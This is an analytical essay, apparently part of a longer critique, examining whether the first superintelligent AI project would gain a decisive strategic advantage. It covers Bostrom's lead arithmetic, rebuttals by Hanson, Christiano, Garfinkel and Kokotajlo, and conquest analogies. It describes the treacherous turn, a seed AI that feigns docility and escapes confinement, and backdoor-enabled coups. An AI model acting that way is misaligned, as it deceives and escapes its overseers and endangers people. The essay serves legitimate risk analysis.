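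Older technologies spread much more slowly. China kept its monopoly on silk production for more than two thousand years, and Europeans mastered porcelain only in the eighteenth century, over a thousand years after the Chinese. Bostrom concludes that lags have been shrinking and that globalization and surveillance may shrink them further. But he expects some minimum lag to remain unless the projects deliberately coordinate. One team will have better staff or hit on a better idea, and even a rival that can see exactly what the leader is doing may need many months to change its approach.

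Having many competing projects doesn't guarantee a close race either. In an endnote on page 275, Bostrom supposes that the projects' completion times follow a normal distribution. With a vast number of projects, the first two would probably finish close together. But the expected gap between them shrinks very slowly as projects are added, and important technologies usually attract no more than a handful of serious competitors. He contrasts the many one-person businesses that design T-shirts with the few companies able to develop the next generation of graphics cards.

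A lead can also shrink if followers copy the leader's ideas, or if a government taxes the leader, seizes its assets or breaks it up as a monopoly. Bostrom compares copying to a racing cyclist sheltering behind the riders in front. A cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter, and a project that falls too far behind may have technology too primitive to use the leader's discoveries. An AI in the lead could also keep secrets better than a company does, since its parts would have no separate interests and no rival could bribe one of them. Bostrom concedes in an endnote that an AI might be especially easy to steal, since a thief could carry the software away on a memory device.

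On page 82, Bostrom concludes that two projects are highly unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, but that several are highly likely to go through a slow one in parallel. For a medium takeoff, he writes that "it could easily go either way".

### A head start of six months

Bostrom then argues that a medium takeoff is more favourable to the leader than this suggests, because two projects may take off at the same time and still finish far apart. Similarly, if one cyclist is slightly ahead of another on a steep climb, the gap widens when the first reaches the top and speeds down the other side.

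In Bostrom's numerical example (pp. 82–83), a project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and another three to reach strong superintelligence, which completes the takeoff. The leader starts six months before the next project, so it reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, while the follower reaches the crossover only in month 15. Bostrom writes that this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and the chance to make its lead permanent by disabling its competitors and forming a singleton.

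The example works because the lead is longer than the three months the leader needs to get from the crossover to the finish. Any lead of more than three months would have the same effect, and five of the six lags in Box 5 are longer than that. With the one-month lag of the race to put a person in space, the follower would reach the crossover two months before the leader finished. But Bostrom chose the nine months and the three months himself, without evidence that a real takeoff would divide up this way. If the final stretch took eight months, a follower six months behind would reach the crossover before the leader finished.

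He also doesn't calculate how far apart two projects would be under the equation in Box 4. The following figures are this text's own arithmetic. Let x be a project's capability as a multiple of its level at the crossover, and t the number of months since it got there. The solution of Box 4's equation is then

x / (1 + x) = ½ × 2^(t/18)

If the follower copies nothing and grows along the same curve as the leader, only later, its position at time t is the leader's position at t minus the lag. Before the crossover, both projects double every 18 months.

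| Leader's level | Follower six months behind | Follower one month behind | Follower one week behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the crossover) | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 20 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 25 | 100 |

When the leader reaches 1,000 times its crossover level, a project six months behind is at only about 3.8 times that level. A project one month behind is at about 25 times, and even one a week behind is at about 100 times, a tenth of the leader's capability. If capability instead kept doubling every 18 months, a six-month lead would always give a 1.26-fold advantage.

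The widening gap comes mainly from the assumption that improvement keeps getting easier. If recalcitrance stayed constant, as in Bostrom's simpler case, growth would settle into a steady exponential, and a lead of a given length would settle at a fixed ratio of capabilities rather than keep widening. A six-month lead would then mean a fourfold advantage if capability doubled every three months, and a 64-fold advantage if it doubled every month. Either advantage could still be important.

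The lead, measured in time, also never grows. A project that is a week behind reaches each level of capability a week after the leader, unless the leader interferes. If progress slowed near some physical limit, the follower would eventually almost catch up. A temporary advantage therefore becomes lasting only if the leader uses it, which is why the leader in Bostrom's example disables its competitors as well as outgrowing them.

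Box 4 also leaves followers less far behind than the example on page 82. In Box 4, the leader takes about 18 months after the crossover to gain a factor of 1,000, so by then a follower six months behind would have been past its own crossover for about a year. In the example, the same follower would not yet have reached its crossover. Both illustrations give the leader a large advantage, but someone can accept the equation without accepting the timings in the example.

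A gap in capability may not amount to the power to dominate the world. In the reading-group discussion of the chapter, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would give a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Otherwise, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

### How "either way" became "likely"

After the six-month example, Bostrom calls such a scenario "a serious possibility" and says it increases the leader's chances even if the takeoff isn't fast. This fairly describes what he has shown. But in chapter 6, which is mainly about what a superintelligence could do, he makes stronger claims about who would dominate.

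On page 95, Bostrom writes that a project controlling the world's first superintelligence "would probably have a decisive strategic advantage". He doesn't limit this claim to any takeoff speed, although by his own analysis several projects would probably go through a slow takeoff together. On page 104 he does mention speed, calling it "likely" that one project will gain such an advantage if the takeoff is fast or medium. For a medium takeoff, this is a stronger claim than his earlier one that it could go "either way".

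This change is partly defensible, because Bostrom wrote "either way" about how many projects would be taking off at once, whereas page 104 is about who would dominate afterwards. The six-month example connects the two by showing how a leader could win even while other projects are taking off. But one example with invented timings can only show that this is possible. To call it likely for medium takeoffs in general, he would need some reason to expect most of them to have a short final stage and a lead longer than that stage. Box 4 gives him a reason to expect acceleration, but only by assuming that recalcitrance keeps falling.

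Chapter 6 also defines "superpowers" in a way that makes it easy to assume a lone superintelligence. Bostrom lists six: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He writes that a full-blown superintelligence would have all of them (p. 93). He later explains that some of them require abilities substantially greater than those of the rest of global civilization combined, and that at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time (p. 104).

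Together, these passages imply that there can't be two full-blown superintelligences of equal ability, because neither would exceed the rest of civilization, which includes the other. This follows from Bostrom's definition, so it isn't evidence about how AI will develop. If two equally capable machines did exist, neither would have the superpowers by that definition. In an endnote on page 279, Bostrom loosens the definition by allowing that two AIs might each have a superpower relative to a part of the world that excludes the other. On that looser definition, though, having a superpower no longer implies being able to overcome every rival.

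### The first of three premises

Chapter 8 restates the result more cautiously. On page 115, Bostrom says he has argued that the first superintelligence "might well get a decisive strategic advantage". He credits this to chapter 6, although the comparison between rivals is in chapter 5. A few lines later, the first premise of his argument for fearing catastrophe is that the first superintelligence might obtain such an advantage and would then be in a position to form a singleton and shape the future. The other two premises come from the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses.

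The summary in chapter 8 (page 116) therefore still presents this as a possibility, with "may" in place of chapter 5's "might", and makes a weaker claim than chapter 6. But it leaves out takeoff speed. Chapter 5 gave different answers for fast, medium and slow takeoffs, while the summary makes one statement about "the first superintelligence". Someone who expects a slow takeoff could accept all of chapter 5 and still have no reason to accept chapter 8's premise.

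Under the first premise, the machine would be able to form a singleton. Whether it would do so depends on its motives, which the other two theses address. Those theses in turn depend on the first premise. Bostrom writes on page 115 that strange goals and a tendency to seek resources don't matter much in weak agents, because these are easy to control and can do little damage. He then goes straight to a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage. The three premises don't settle what would happen with an agent between these two cases, one too strong for people to control easily but not strong enough to defeat its rivals.

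Later in the chapter, Bostrom mostly uses a decisive strategic advantage as a condition. He imagines an AI whose final goal is to make people smile, and which does so by paralysing their faces into permanent grins. Another AI, trained by reward, behaves well until it can seize control of the reward mechanism. If a superintelligence with a goal like these obtains a decisive strategic advantage, he writes on page 122, "it is game over for humanity". He concludes the chapter on page 126 by saying that scenarios in which a machine gains such an advantage deserve "grave concern".

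The singleton has a more direct role in what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. While an AI is weak, it cooperates, and it cooperates more as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning, "forms a singleton" and begins to remake the world according to its own goals. Bostrom concludes that good behaviour in a confined environment is poor evidence of safety, because an unfriendly AI would have reason to behave well there too. He includes the singleton in his definition of the turn (p. 119), so he stipulates that the AI succeeds. His warning about testing would still apply to an AI that struck and lost to a rival.

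Other writers have restated the first step with different degrees of confidence. Brundage's *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a largely favourable review, reports Bostrom as arguing that one project "might" get far enough ahead to achieve its goals worldwide. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, which reconstructs the argument to criticise it, says some superintelligent agent is "likely" to acquire a decisive strategic advantage, wording closer to page 104 than to chapter 8. The Karlsruhe argument map, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, states this premise without a hedge but concludes only that catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome".

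## Does a lead become decisive?

In the first two steps of the classic argument, one project's head start grows into a decisive strategic advantage. Several critics accept that machines may one day outperform people at nearly everything, but doubt that one project could get so far ahead of all the others.

### Innovation in small pieces

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that there will be what he calls a "local explosion", in which a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources builds a machine that becomes able to take over the world within weeks. At first, the machine is less capable than an ordinary person with ordinary tools. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on the blog they shared, and again in a live debate in 2011. Hanson returned to the subject when Bostrom's book came out, because he thought the book assumed such an explosion without giving a reason to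 expect one.

Hanson's objection starts from his view that intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, and that a mind is good at many tasks because it combines many well-made parts, or modules. A machine that is good at nearly everything would need thousands of them, so a clever team could not make it much better by improving any single part. The team would have to make far more innovations than the projects that built nuclear weapons and rockets. Meanwhile, the rest of the world is working on the same kinds of parts and selling the improvements.

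Hanson compares this to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming, that it will be powerful, and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry and waves it in the town square until everyone bows down. Industry actually required thousands of inventions, and thousands of people run it in thousands of places.

Hanson also has some evidence about how innovation usually goes. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks that most innovation consists of many small advances and a few bigger ones, and that academic progress is not "lumpy" in any field when measured by citations. Katja Grace quotes his recollection that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice between reasonable architectures (overall system designs) make a huge difference.

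The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a plausible counterexample to that last claim. But researchers at Google published it in 2017, and other companies soon built on it. A big discovery gives its discoverer a long lead only if others can't use it, so the transformer is evidence against Hanson's view of lumpiness but supports his view of how progress spreads.

Better software makes it easier to write more software, but this feedback doesn't automatically favor the leader. If it helps outsiders nearly as much as the leading project, the whole world speeds up together. A project could cut itself off to stop others from using its discoveries, but it would then lose the income from selling them.

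The natural reply is that Hanson's description fits only until the crossover, after which feedback inside the project is no longer like feedback outside. Grace asked her reading group why money invested at interest grows steadily while intelligence is supposed to explode, and a commenter made a related point. The commenter said that using intelligence to improve one's own mental architecture would be an entirely new field of investment, and that modern economic growth looks steady from inside but would look explosive to someone from a premodern society.

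The comparison with industry also has a weakness. Unlike a nation's factories, a program can be copied by anyone who has the files and enough computers, however many modules it contains. One group might therefore come to control a single system that contains thousands of inventions.

This reply explains how a project could pull away after the crossover, but not why only one project would be near the crossover when it happens, which is Hanson's main question. If the modules come from everywhere and are for sale, several projects should be able to assemble them at about the same time. AI Impacts also reports Hanson's view that human-level AI is probably at least a century away. That forecast looks much too long in 2026, but his argument about how innovation spreads doesn't depend on it.

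### A ten-thousandfold gain

Paul Christiano wrote in a guest contribution to Grace's reading group that new technologies typically spread through the whole world, or in wartime stay within one country or coalition. He argued that a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage makes up for its size. The group will usually sell or lease the technology, because a technology is more useful when more people use it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He found such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

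A billion dollars' worth of work multiplied by 10,000 is $10 trillion, which Christiano later acknowledged would be only a modest fraction of world output. He added that a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. The estimate is rough and depends heavily on the budget. A project that starts with $100 billion needs only a hundredfold gain to reach the same $10 trillion.

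One reader objected that the requirement was too strong, because a project could dominate the world without producing most of its wealth. It might target something smaller, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal wealth faster than other people create it. Christiano answered that theft works only if the project is better at it than the rest of the world, and that AI looks more suited to production than to war. He thought it more likely that governments would seize an economically dominant firm's assets than that the firm would get away with robbing everyone.

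Christiano did see another way for a small company to become dominant. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable resource in the world, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent. The change would have to be fast and unexpected, because otherwise investors would bid up the price of AI research in advance. He thought this was not too likely, but worth thinking about.

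Grace added that even enormous capability might not amount to a strategic advantage. Copies of one AI could together be worth more than all human work and still serve many different owners. She also compared the choice between selling and hoarding to the invention of writing. Keeping writing secret in order to seize power would have been a bad plan for a lone inventor, because one person can't do much with a secret alphabet. The plan might still have appealed to an inventor who saw writing as a way to speed up all further progress.

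Even if the exact figure is wrong, Christiano's threshold shows why nobody can judge a lead by its length alone. If two projects grow along the same steady exponential curve and the follower copies nothing, the leader has a 10,000-fold advantage when its lead is a little over 13 doubling times long. The table compares that lead with the six lags between the American and Soviet programmes in Bostrom's Box 5.

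| Time for capability to double | Lead worth a 10,000-fold advantage | Cold War lags longer than this |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | About 20 years | 0 of 6 |
| 3 months | About 3 years and 4 months | 2 of 6 |
| 1 month | About 13 months | 3 of 6 |
| 1 week | About 13 weeks | 5 of 6 |
| 1 day | About 13 days | 6 of 6 |

A 13-month lead would hardly matter if capability doubled every 18 months, but it would meet Christiano's threshold if capability doubled every month. If a project needed only a hundredfold gain, every lead in the table would be half as long. The table equates capability with productivity, which may overstate the leader's advantage. For example, an AI that plans ten thousand times better can't build a factory ten thousand times faster if it has to wait for cement to set.

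So Bostrom and Christiano disagree largely about the first column. Someone who expects growth at the top row's pace should find a decisive lead hard to believe, while someone who expects the bottom row's pace should think one is hard to avoid unless the follower can copy the leader within days.

### If progress is gradual

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected to the classic scenario in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He described it as a "brain in a box" scenario, in which one system makes a massive jump in ability and suddenly exists in a world that contains nothing like it. He didn't think it was clear that we should expect such jumps, or even find them plausible.

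Garfinkel instead imagined AI systems taking over more human tasks year by year, as they had already done with chess and some kinds of image recognition. He expected that their generality, their independence and the length of time over which they act could also grow gradually. Eventually someone would build the first system able to do everything a person can. By then, AI systems might already do most things better than people, and many other very capable systems would exist alongside the new one. Some of its predecessors would have been superintelligent in particular ways.

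Such a world would have more time to prepare. Garfinkel compared this to climate change, which people have seen coming and are still not handling well, but which would be far worse if everyone woke up one day to a different climate. He also expected safety problems to appear first in milder forms. If advanced AIs worked throughout the economy and some of them tended to deceive their designers, people would probably notice smaller failures before any system could destroy the world.

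A defender of the classic argument can reply with Bostrom's treacherous turn: an AI that hides its goals while it is weak won't produce the small failures that people are supposed to learn from. But this reply only works if every earlier system with bad goals hides them successfully. If there are many less capable AIs, some of them should try to hide their goals and fail.

The other reply is that progress can be gradual without being slow. If capability doubles every week, its growth is smooth, but a lead of a few months is enormous. Garfinkel's objection is strong against the brain in a box, a system that appears suddenly, but weaker against a project that is on the same curve as everyone else and further along when the curve gets steep. Whether that project's lead becomes decisive depends on whether the surrounding systems keep pace, and gradual progress alone doesn't guarantee that they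 will.

Garfinkel thought work on AI was among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but he objected to how little scrutiny the arguments had received, given the money and careers people were committing because of them.

### A decisive lead without a sudden jump

The most detailed defence of the claim that a lead can become decisive accepts most of what Hanson and Christiano say. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) assumed that the arrival of advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, a description he took from Christiano. In this scenario, which he called a soft takeoff, no project would out-innovate the rest of the world combined. He still gave a chance of 30 per cent or more that one project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

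The argument has four premises:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology could have taken over the world.
2. When progress speeds up, the lead that a power needs shrinks in proportion. At 10 to 100 times the pace, three years to about four months would be enough.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common between technology projects.
4. The leading AI project has a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for a few years while progress accelerates.

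For the first premise, Kokotajlo uses Elo ratings from chess, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about nine games out of ten. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane facing planes 30 years older would be limited mainly by its ammunition. He says he is not a historian, but it is hard to deny that 30 years was a very large military advantage in that period.

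These examples concern whole countries, however, while the conclusion is about a project. A company from 30 years in the future would have remarkable products but no navy, and the government of the country it arrived in could use the police against it. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress accelerated, but he disagreed about companies. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He was thinking of a company that is taken over by its own AIs and then takes over the US government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some "skullduggery".

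The fourth premise holds only if the leader keeps its discoveries to itself. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying wouldn't speed up as much as research, because people would still work in ordinary human institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its bomb. He also thought the leader could afford not to sell its technology. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company kept paying. England failed to stop its industrial technology from leaving the country, but Kokotajlo thought that a whole economy leaks much more than one laboratory.

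Christiano mainly replied that a project that hoards its secrets also cuts itself off from other people's. Companies routinely pay to use one another's private technology. A project that refuses to sell has less money to buy technology, computers and energy, while its competitors keep growing. DeepMind could rely on its parent company's money because its research wasn't yet producing much that others wanted to buy. If AI drove rapid growth, forgoing sales would be far more expensive, and an investor who was rich one year might be relatively poor the next. Christiano also disputed that AI progress comes mainly from rare individuals talking to one another. He thought computing power, energy, data and other software mattered more, and a project can't hoard most of those.

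The leader might get around this by selling a service while keeping the method secret, as search engine companies do. A government could also tax the booming economy and spend the revenue on a secret project. Both suggestions make the premise more plausible, and the second makes a state the likely leader.

In early 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew the argument himself. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) locates the mistake in the fourth premise, where he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. He thought the many critical comments on his original post had all missed this mistake.

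Suppose a leader has 300 ideas that its nearest rival lacks. If the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the leader is three years ahead. If progress then speeds up tenfold and nearly all the new ideas are public, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the leader's 300 secret ideas keep it less than four months ahead. It would need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

The example also shows why the second premise helps less than it seems to. Thirty years at 100 ideas a year produces 3,000 ideas, and so does three years at 1,000 ideas a year. The lead needed to dominate the world is the same when measured in ideas, so the acceleration has brought the leader no closer to it. A reader of the review suggested that the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that his model was "a bit janky".

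He explained the mistake with two identical cars that accelerate up the same ramp onto a motorway. If one enters three seconds after the other, the distance between them grows, but the second car still reaches the top three seconds after the first. Projects that rely only on their own discoveries behave this way. If the leader instead finds only 10 per cent of its new ideas itself and takes the rest from public research, the effect is like a strong wind that supplies 90 per cent of the acceleration and pushes both cars equally. The distance between them then grows slightly, while the gap in seconds shrinks a great deal.

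The correction's effect therefore depends heavily on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own private work. Before the crossover, the correction applies fully. After it, a leader that keeps its results secret can hold its lead in time steady while growth gets faster, so each month of the lead becomes worth more. The correction weakens the argument for a decisive lead in a widely shared takeoff, but not in the scenario Bostrom describes, where one project outpaces everyone else's research.

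Kokotajlo kept part of his view, including the claims that 30 years would have been enough and that leads of months to years are common now. He also thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage, though he didn't show where that figure came from. When a commenter suggested that research might speed up more than spying, he agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would be enough.

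### Five hundred men and an empire

Christiano's estimate compares a team with the whole world economy. Kokotajlo thought this was the wrong comparison, because conquerors have often started with far fewer resources than the people they defeated. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) gives three examples.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage and defeated a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. He then lost the capital in a revolt and retook it in 1521. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed its emperor and ruled through puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized enough ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513 to carry out his king's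 plan for controlling its trade.

Kokotajlo attributes the Spaniards' success to better technology and greater experience of conquest and diplomacy. They were good at judging whom they could win over and when they could get away with breaking a promise. He concludes that an AI might not need miraculous inventions or more power than everyone else combined to take control. It could be only somewhat better than its opponents at technology and strategy, and act through human allies. People with AI advisers would then fight people without them, and the advisers would end up in charge.

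Critics answered that disease was the main reason for the conquests, since smallpox and other Old World infections devastated societies that had no immunity. Kokotajlo pointed out that disease played no part in Afonso's success. He also argued that even if disease had cut the native societies' strength by 90 per cent, the Spaniards would still have been enormously outnumbered. One critic thought this missed the effect on institutions, because a society that loses nine-tenths of its people may no longer have a working chain of command. Kokotajlo first added a caveat limiting his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, then removed it after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed.

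The order of events supports him in part. Smallpox swept through Mexico only after Cortés had held the emperor hostage and fought his way out of the capital, so it can't explain his early success, but it did come before the final assault. In Peru, a devastating plague and a civil war were under way when Pizarro arrived.

Cortés's allies are a bigger problem for the headline numbers. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. One could say that a small group of foreigners joined, and then took over, a rebellion against an unpopular empire. Kokotajlo can accept that description, because an AI could exploit human quarrels in the same way. But the conquest then depended on divisions among the victims, and on the strength of the whole coalition at the end.

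The strongest of his three cases, Afonso's, is also the most limited conquest. Afonso had no plague or civil war to help him, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons. But his ships were better, he wanted only to take and hold ports, and he left the region's great empires standing. The Spaniards did overthrow whole empires, but they faced people who had never seen horses, steel armour or guns. Even then, they did not completely control the Inca lands until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

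The conquistadors had a technological lead because Europe and the Americas had developed separately for thousands of years, so none of Europe's inventions had reached the Aztecs. AI companies constantly learn from one another, so the conquest doesn't support step 1 of the argument, that an AI project would get far ahead of its competitors. It does support step 2, because it shows that a group that is ahead might need less of an advantage than Christiano's comparison suggests, especially if its opponents don't understand what it can do.

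Kokotajlo's stories also only loosely support the idea of a single winner, because the conquistadors fought and betrayed one another throughout. He took this as evidence that AIs could conquer the world even while competing fiercely with each other. That would be a disaster for people, but it wouldn't require one AI to defeat the rest.

### What a short lead can tell us

No AI company in 2026 can disarm its competitors or overrule the governments of the major powers, so none has a decisive lead. If rivals can match a new model within a few months, its maker evidently hasn't been able to stop them, and its discoveries are probably not very hard to copy or find independently. Frequent changes in which company leads would be further evidence that a small lead doesn't keep growing under present conditions. This fits Hanson's and Christiano's expectations better than the brain-in-a-box scenario.

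Released products may understate the lead, because a company can use its best system internally for months before releasing it. In Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" just as their systems start to speed up research. A comparison of public models would then show a close race even if one company were far ahead internally.

The larger difficulty is that a short lead before the crossover is a poor guide to how much the same lead will matter afterwards. Suppose two projects have been doubling their capability every month, and the leader is three months ahead and therefore eight times as capable. The leader then hands its research to its AI, the follower does the same three months later, and neither copies the other. How the gap changes after that depends on whether the feedback sustains itself, meaning that each doubling comes faster than the one before.

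If ideas get harder to find, and each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last, the leader needs about 26 months for its next ten doublings. By then, it has gone from being eight times as capable as the follower to about one and a half times. If each doubling instead takes 20 per cent less time than the last, ten of them take about four and a half months, and the leader ends up about 350 times as capable as the follower. The lead is three months in both cases, so nobody could tell which case would follow by measuring the gap on the day before the handover.

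We can't tell which case we are in just from the fact that research has been automated. A company could have AIs do nearly all of its work and still find that each improvement takes more work than the last. The automated researchers would also need computers to run experiments on, and computers are harder to add than copies of a program. To know whether a lead was becoming dangerous, an observer would therefore have to watch how long successive improvements take and how much of the leader's progress its rivals can obtain.

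Copying could change the result completely. In the reading-group discussion that Grace hosted, one participant asked why a government with access to the leader's code would need months to change its approach, as Bostrom suggested, when it could just run the code. Another answered that the government might take a while to realise that its own technology was going to lose, and that the code might be written for different computers. A two-month delay would hardly matter if capability doubled every year and a half, but if it doubled every week, the leader would be about 400 times as capable as the stolen copy by the time the copy was running.

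## Would the winner take control, and would it be a single agent?

The third step of the classic argument is that a project far enough ahead to dominate the world would use its advantage to form a singleton. Bostrom doesn't take this for granted. At the end of chapter 5 (pp. 87–90), he discusses why a winner might hold back and why an AI would have fewer reasons to do so than people would. He argues much less for the step's other claim, that the winner acts as a single agent.

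### What the United States did with the bomb

Bostrom's historical example, which he calls only "vaguely analogous", is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. He describes two ways the United States could have used it to create a singleton. The violent way was to build up its arsenal, then threaten to destroy, and if necessary destroy, the industry behind any rival's nuclear programme. Some prominent intellectuals supported this approach, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann.

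The milder way was to trade the monopoly for a strong international government, and the United States proposed a version of this in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, it would have handed its nuclear monopoly to a United Nations agency that would also have controlled uranium and thorium mining. The permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that none of them could block its own punishment. Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and an arms race followed.

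It is doubtful that the United States had a decisive advantage that it declined to use. Bostrom writes only that it "may have had, or been in a position to achieve" one. In the reading-group discussion that Grace hosted, one participant thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs while it built more. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recently lost a huge amount of territory and most of its manufacturing to the Germans and survived. Losing a few more cities might have provoked it into overrunning the rest of Europe. If that is right, the United States couldn't have won without heavy losses, and its restraint tells us little about whether a country that could would hold back.

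### What would hold an AI back

Bostrom lists several things that might stop a human organization from using a decisive advantage and gives a reason why each might not stop an AI. The reasons depend on different assumptions.

| What restrains people | Why it might not restrain an AI | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Extra resources matter less and less to them | An AI might value every extra unit equally | An open-ended goal |
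| They avoid risk, settle for "good enough" or refuse to do certain things | An artificial agent need not follow such rules | The AI lacks these rules |
| They can't tell what would happen after they took power | A superintelligence might see more clearly | Better forecasting |
| Their fellow conspirators might turn on them | A unified agent has no fellow conspirators | The AI is one agent |
| Conquest costs too much | Better technology makes it cheaper | A large technological lead |

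To illustrate the first restraint, Bostrom says that a person typically won't stake all her capital on a fifty-fifty chance of doubling it, and that a state won't risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of a tenfold expansion. On average, both bets break even (½ × 2 = 1 and 0.1 × 10 = 1). An agent that valued every unit equally would be indifferent to them, and would accept either if the odds improved even slightly. It would take the territorial bet at an 11 per cent chance of success, despite an 89 per cent chance of losing everything, so it would be dangerous even if its strategic advantage were doubtful.

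The first two rows of the table therefore require something close to chapter 8's unbounded maximizer, an agent that always wants more of something and takes whatever action offers the most of it on average. In chapter 5, Bostrom leaves an AI's motives for later and says only that it "need not" have human preferences or decision rules. That claim is about what is possible, so it can't show that a typical AI would lack these restraints.

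The last row doesn't require the winner to have unusual motives. Bostrom imagines a nation that could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, or one that could persuade foreign populations to lay down their arms with an extremely effective propaganda campaign. An ordinary government might find either option tempting. If that government planned to set up a fair and representative world government, Bostrom isn't sure there would be a good moral objection.

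So whether the argument needs a maximizer depends on the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner could take over safely and with little effort, even a cautious agent with limited aims might do it. If success were only fairly likely, the winner would have to be willing to risk failure, and the argument would have to rely on the maximizer from chapter 8.

In that chapter, Bostrom tries to show that giving an AI a limited goal wouldn't make it safe. An AI told to make at least one million paperclips could never be certain that it had succeeded, so it might go on making them to reduce the tiny chance that it had fallen short. Bostrom writes that there is "nothing to be lost" by continuing, which is true only if nobody can punish the AI for doing so. If people could still shut the AI down before it reached a million, the AI would be foolish to make a risky bid for world power just to be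 slightly surer of its total.

People may also seize power out of fear, which Bostrom's list of restraints doesn't cover. In *Superintelligence 28*, a later post for the same reading group, a commenter argued that the first to gain power would have to suppress all the others, because several centres of power would almost certainly end up fighting a cyberwar or an outright war. A government could reason this way without wanting unlimited resources. Russell, for example, seems to have wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war so that it would accept the Baruch Plan.

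Similar proposals exist for AI. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive strategic advantage and could use it to stop all other AI programmes by threats or force. Some supporters of the doctrine instead want a coalition of democracies aligned with the United States to take the lead and then use diplomacy to press other countries to accept limits on the technology. This resembles the Baruch Plan, except that the other countries might not be able to refuse as Stalin did.

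### From a project to a machine

The winner in Bostrom's book is at first a project and later an AI. The shift begins in chapter 5. On page 88, after listing what might restrain a human organization, he asks "what if" a superintelligent artificial agent had the advantage instead. His conclusion on pages 89–90 is about "a future power with superintelligence", which could mean a government that owns such a machine or the machine itself. In chapter 6 he first attributes the power to the system rather than the project.

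That last change needs the most support, because the machine has to take the advantage from the people who built it. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers create a "seed AI", which can improve itself and becomes better at designing AI than they are. It hides its progress and pretends to be docile. If they have confined it to an isolated computer, it persuades someone to connect it to the internet or hacks its way out. Eventually it acts openly and, according to the summary in *Superintelligence 8*, may begin by killing people to remove opposition.

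This account of how an AI could turn on its makers assumes that the AI wants power and has no peers. Bostrom is open about both assumptions. He also says in chapter 8 that he still needs to examine whether a project could keep its AI from gaining a decisive advantage. If it could, the restraints on human organizations, including the fear of betrayal, would matter again.

Bostrom illustrates that fear with 100 people in a position to seize power. Sixty of them could take over and shut out the other 40. But then 35 of the 60 could shut out the other 25, and 20 of those 35 could shut out the remaining 15. Since nobody can be sure of ending up among the winners, all of them have good reason to uphold the existing rules. Bostrom says this problem wouldn't affect a unified AI, but he concedes in an endnote that it might affect a group of people who control one, unless they had found new ways to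 bind themselves to an agreement.

An obedient AI could also make betrayal easier. Someone who wants to overthrow a government normally needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse to help. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence uses it to override every existing political or military authority. An engineer might manage this by hiding a backdoor in the system. Even if the AI never disobeyed anyone, control could therefore pass from a country to one person with human goals.

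### Perfectly loyal parts

Whether the winner is a single agent already matters in chapter 5, before Bostrom asks what a winner would do. On page 79, he argues that an AI could grow without some of the problems of a large organization, because its modules "need not have individual preferences" that conflict with those of the whole system. He adds that "having perfectly loyal parts" would help the AI pursue secret long-term plans, and that this loyalty could help it keep its discoveries from competitors. On page 89, he returns to the AI's unity, which removes the fear of betrayal.

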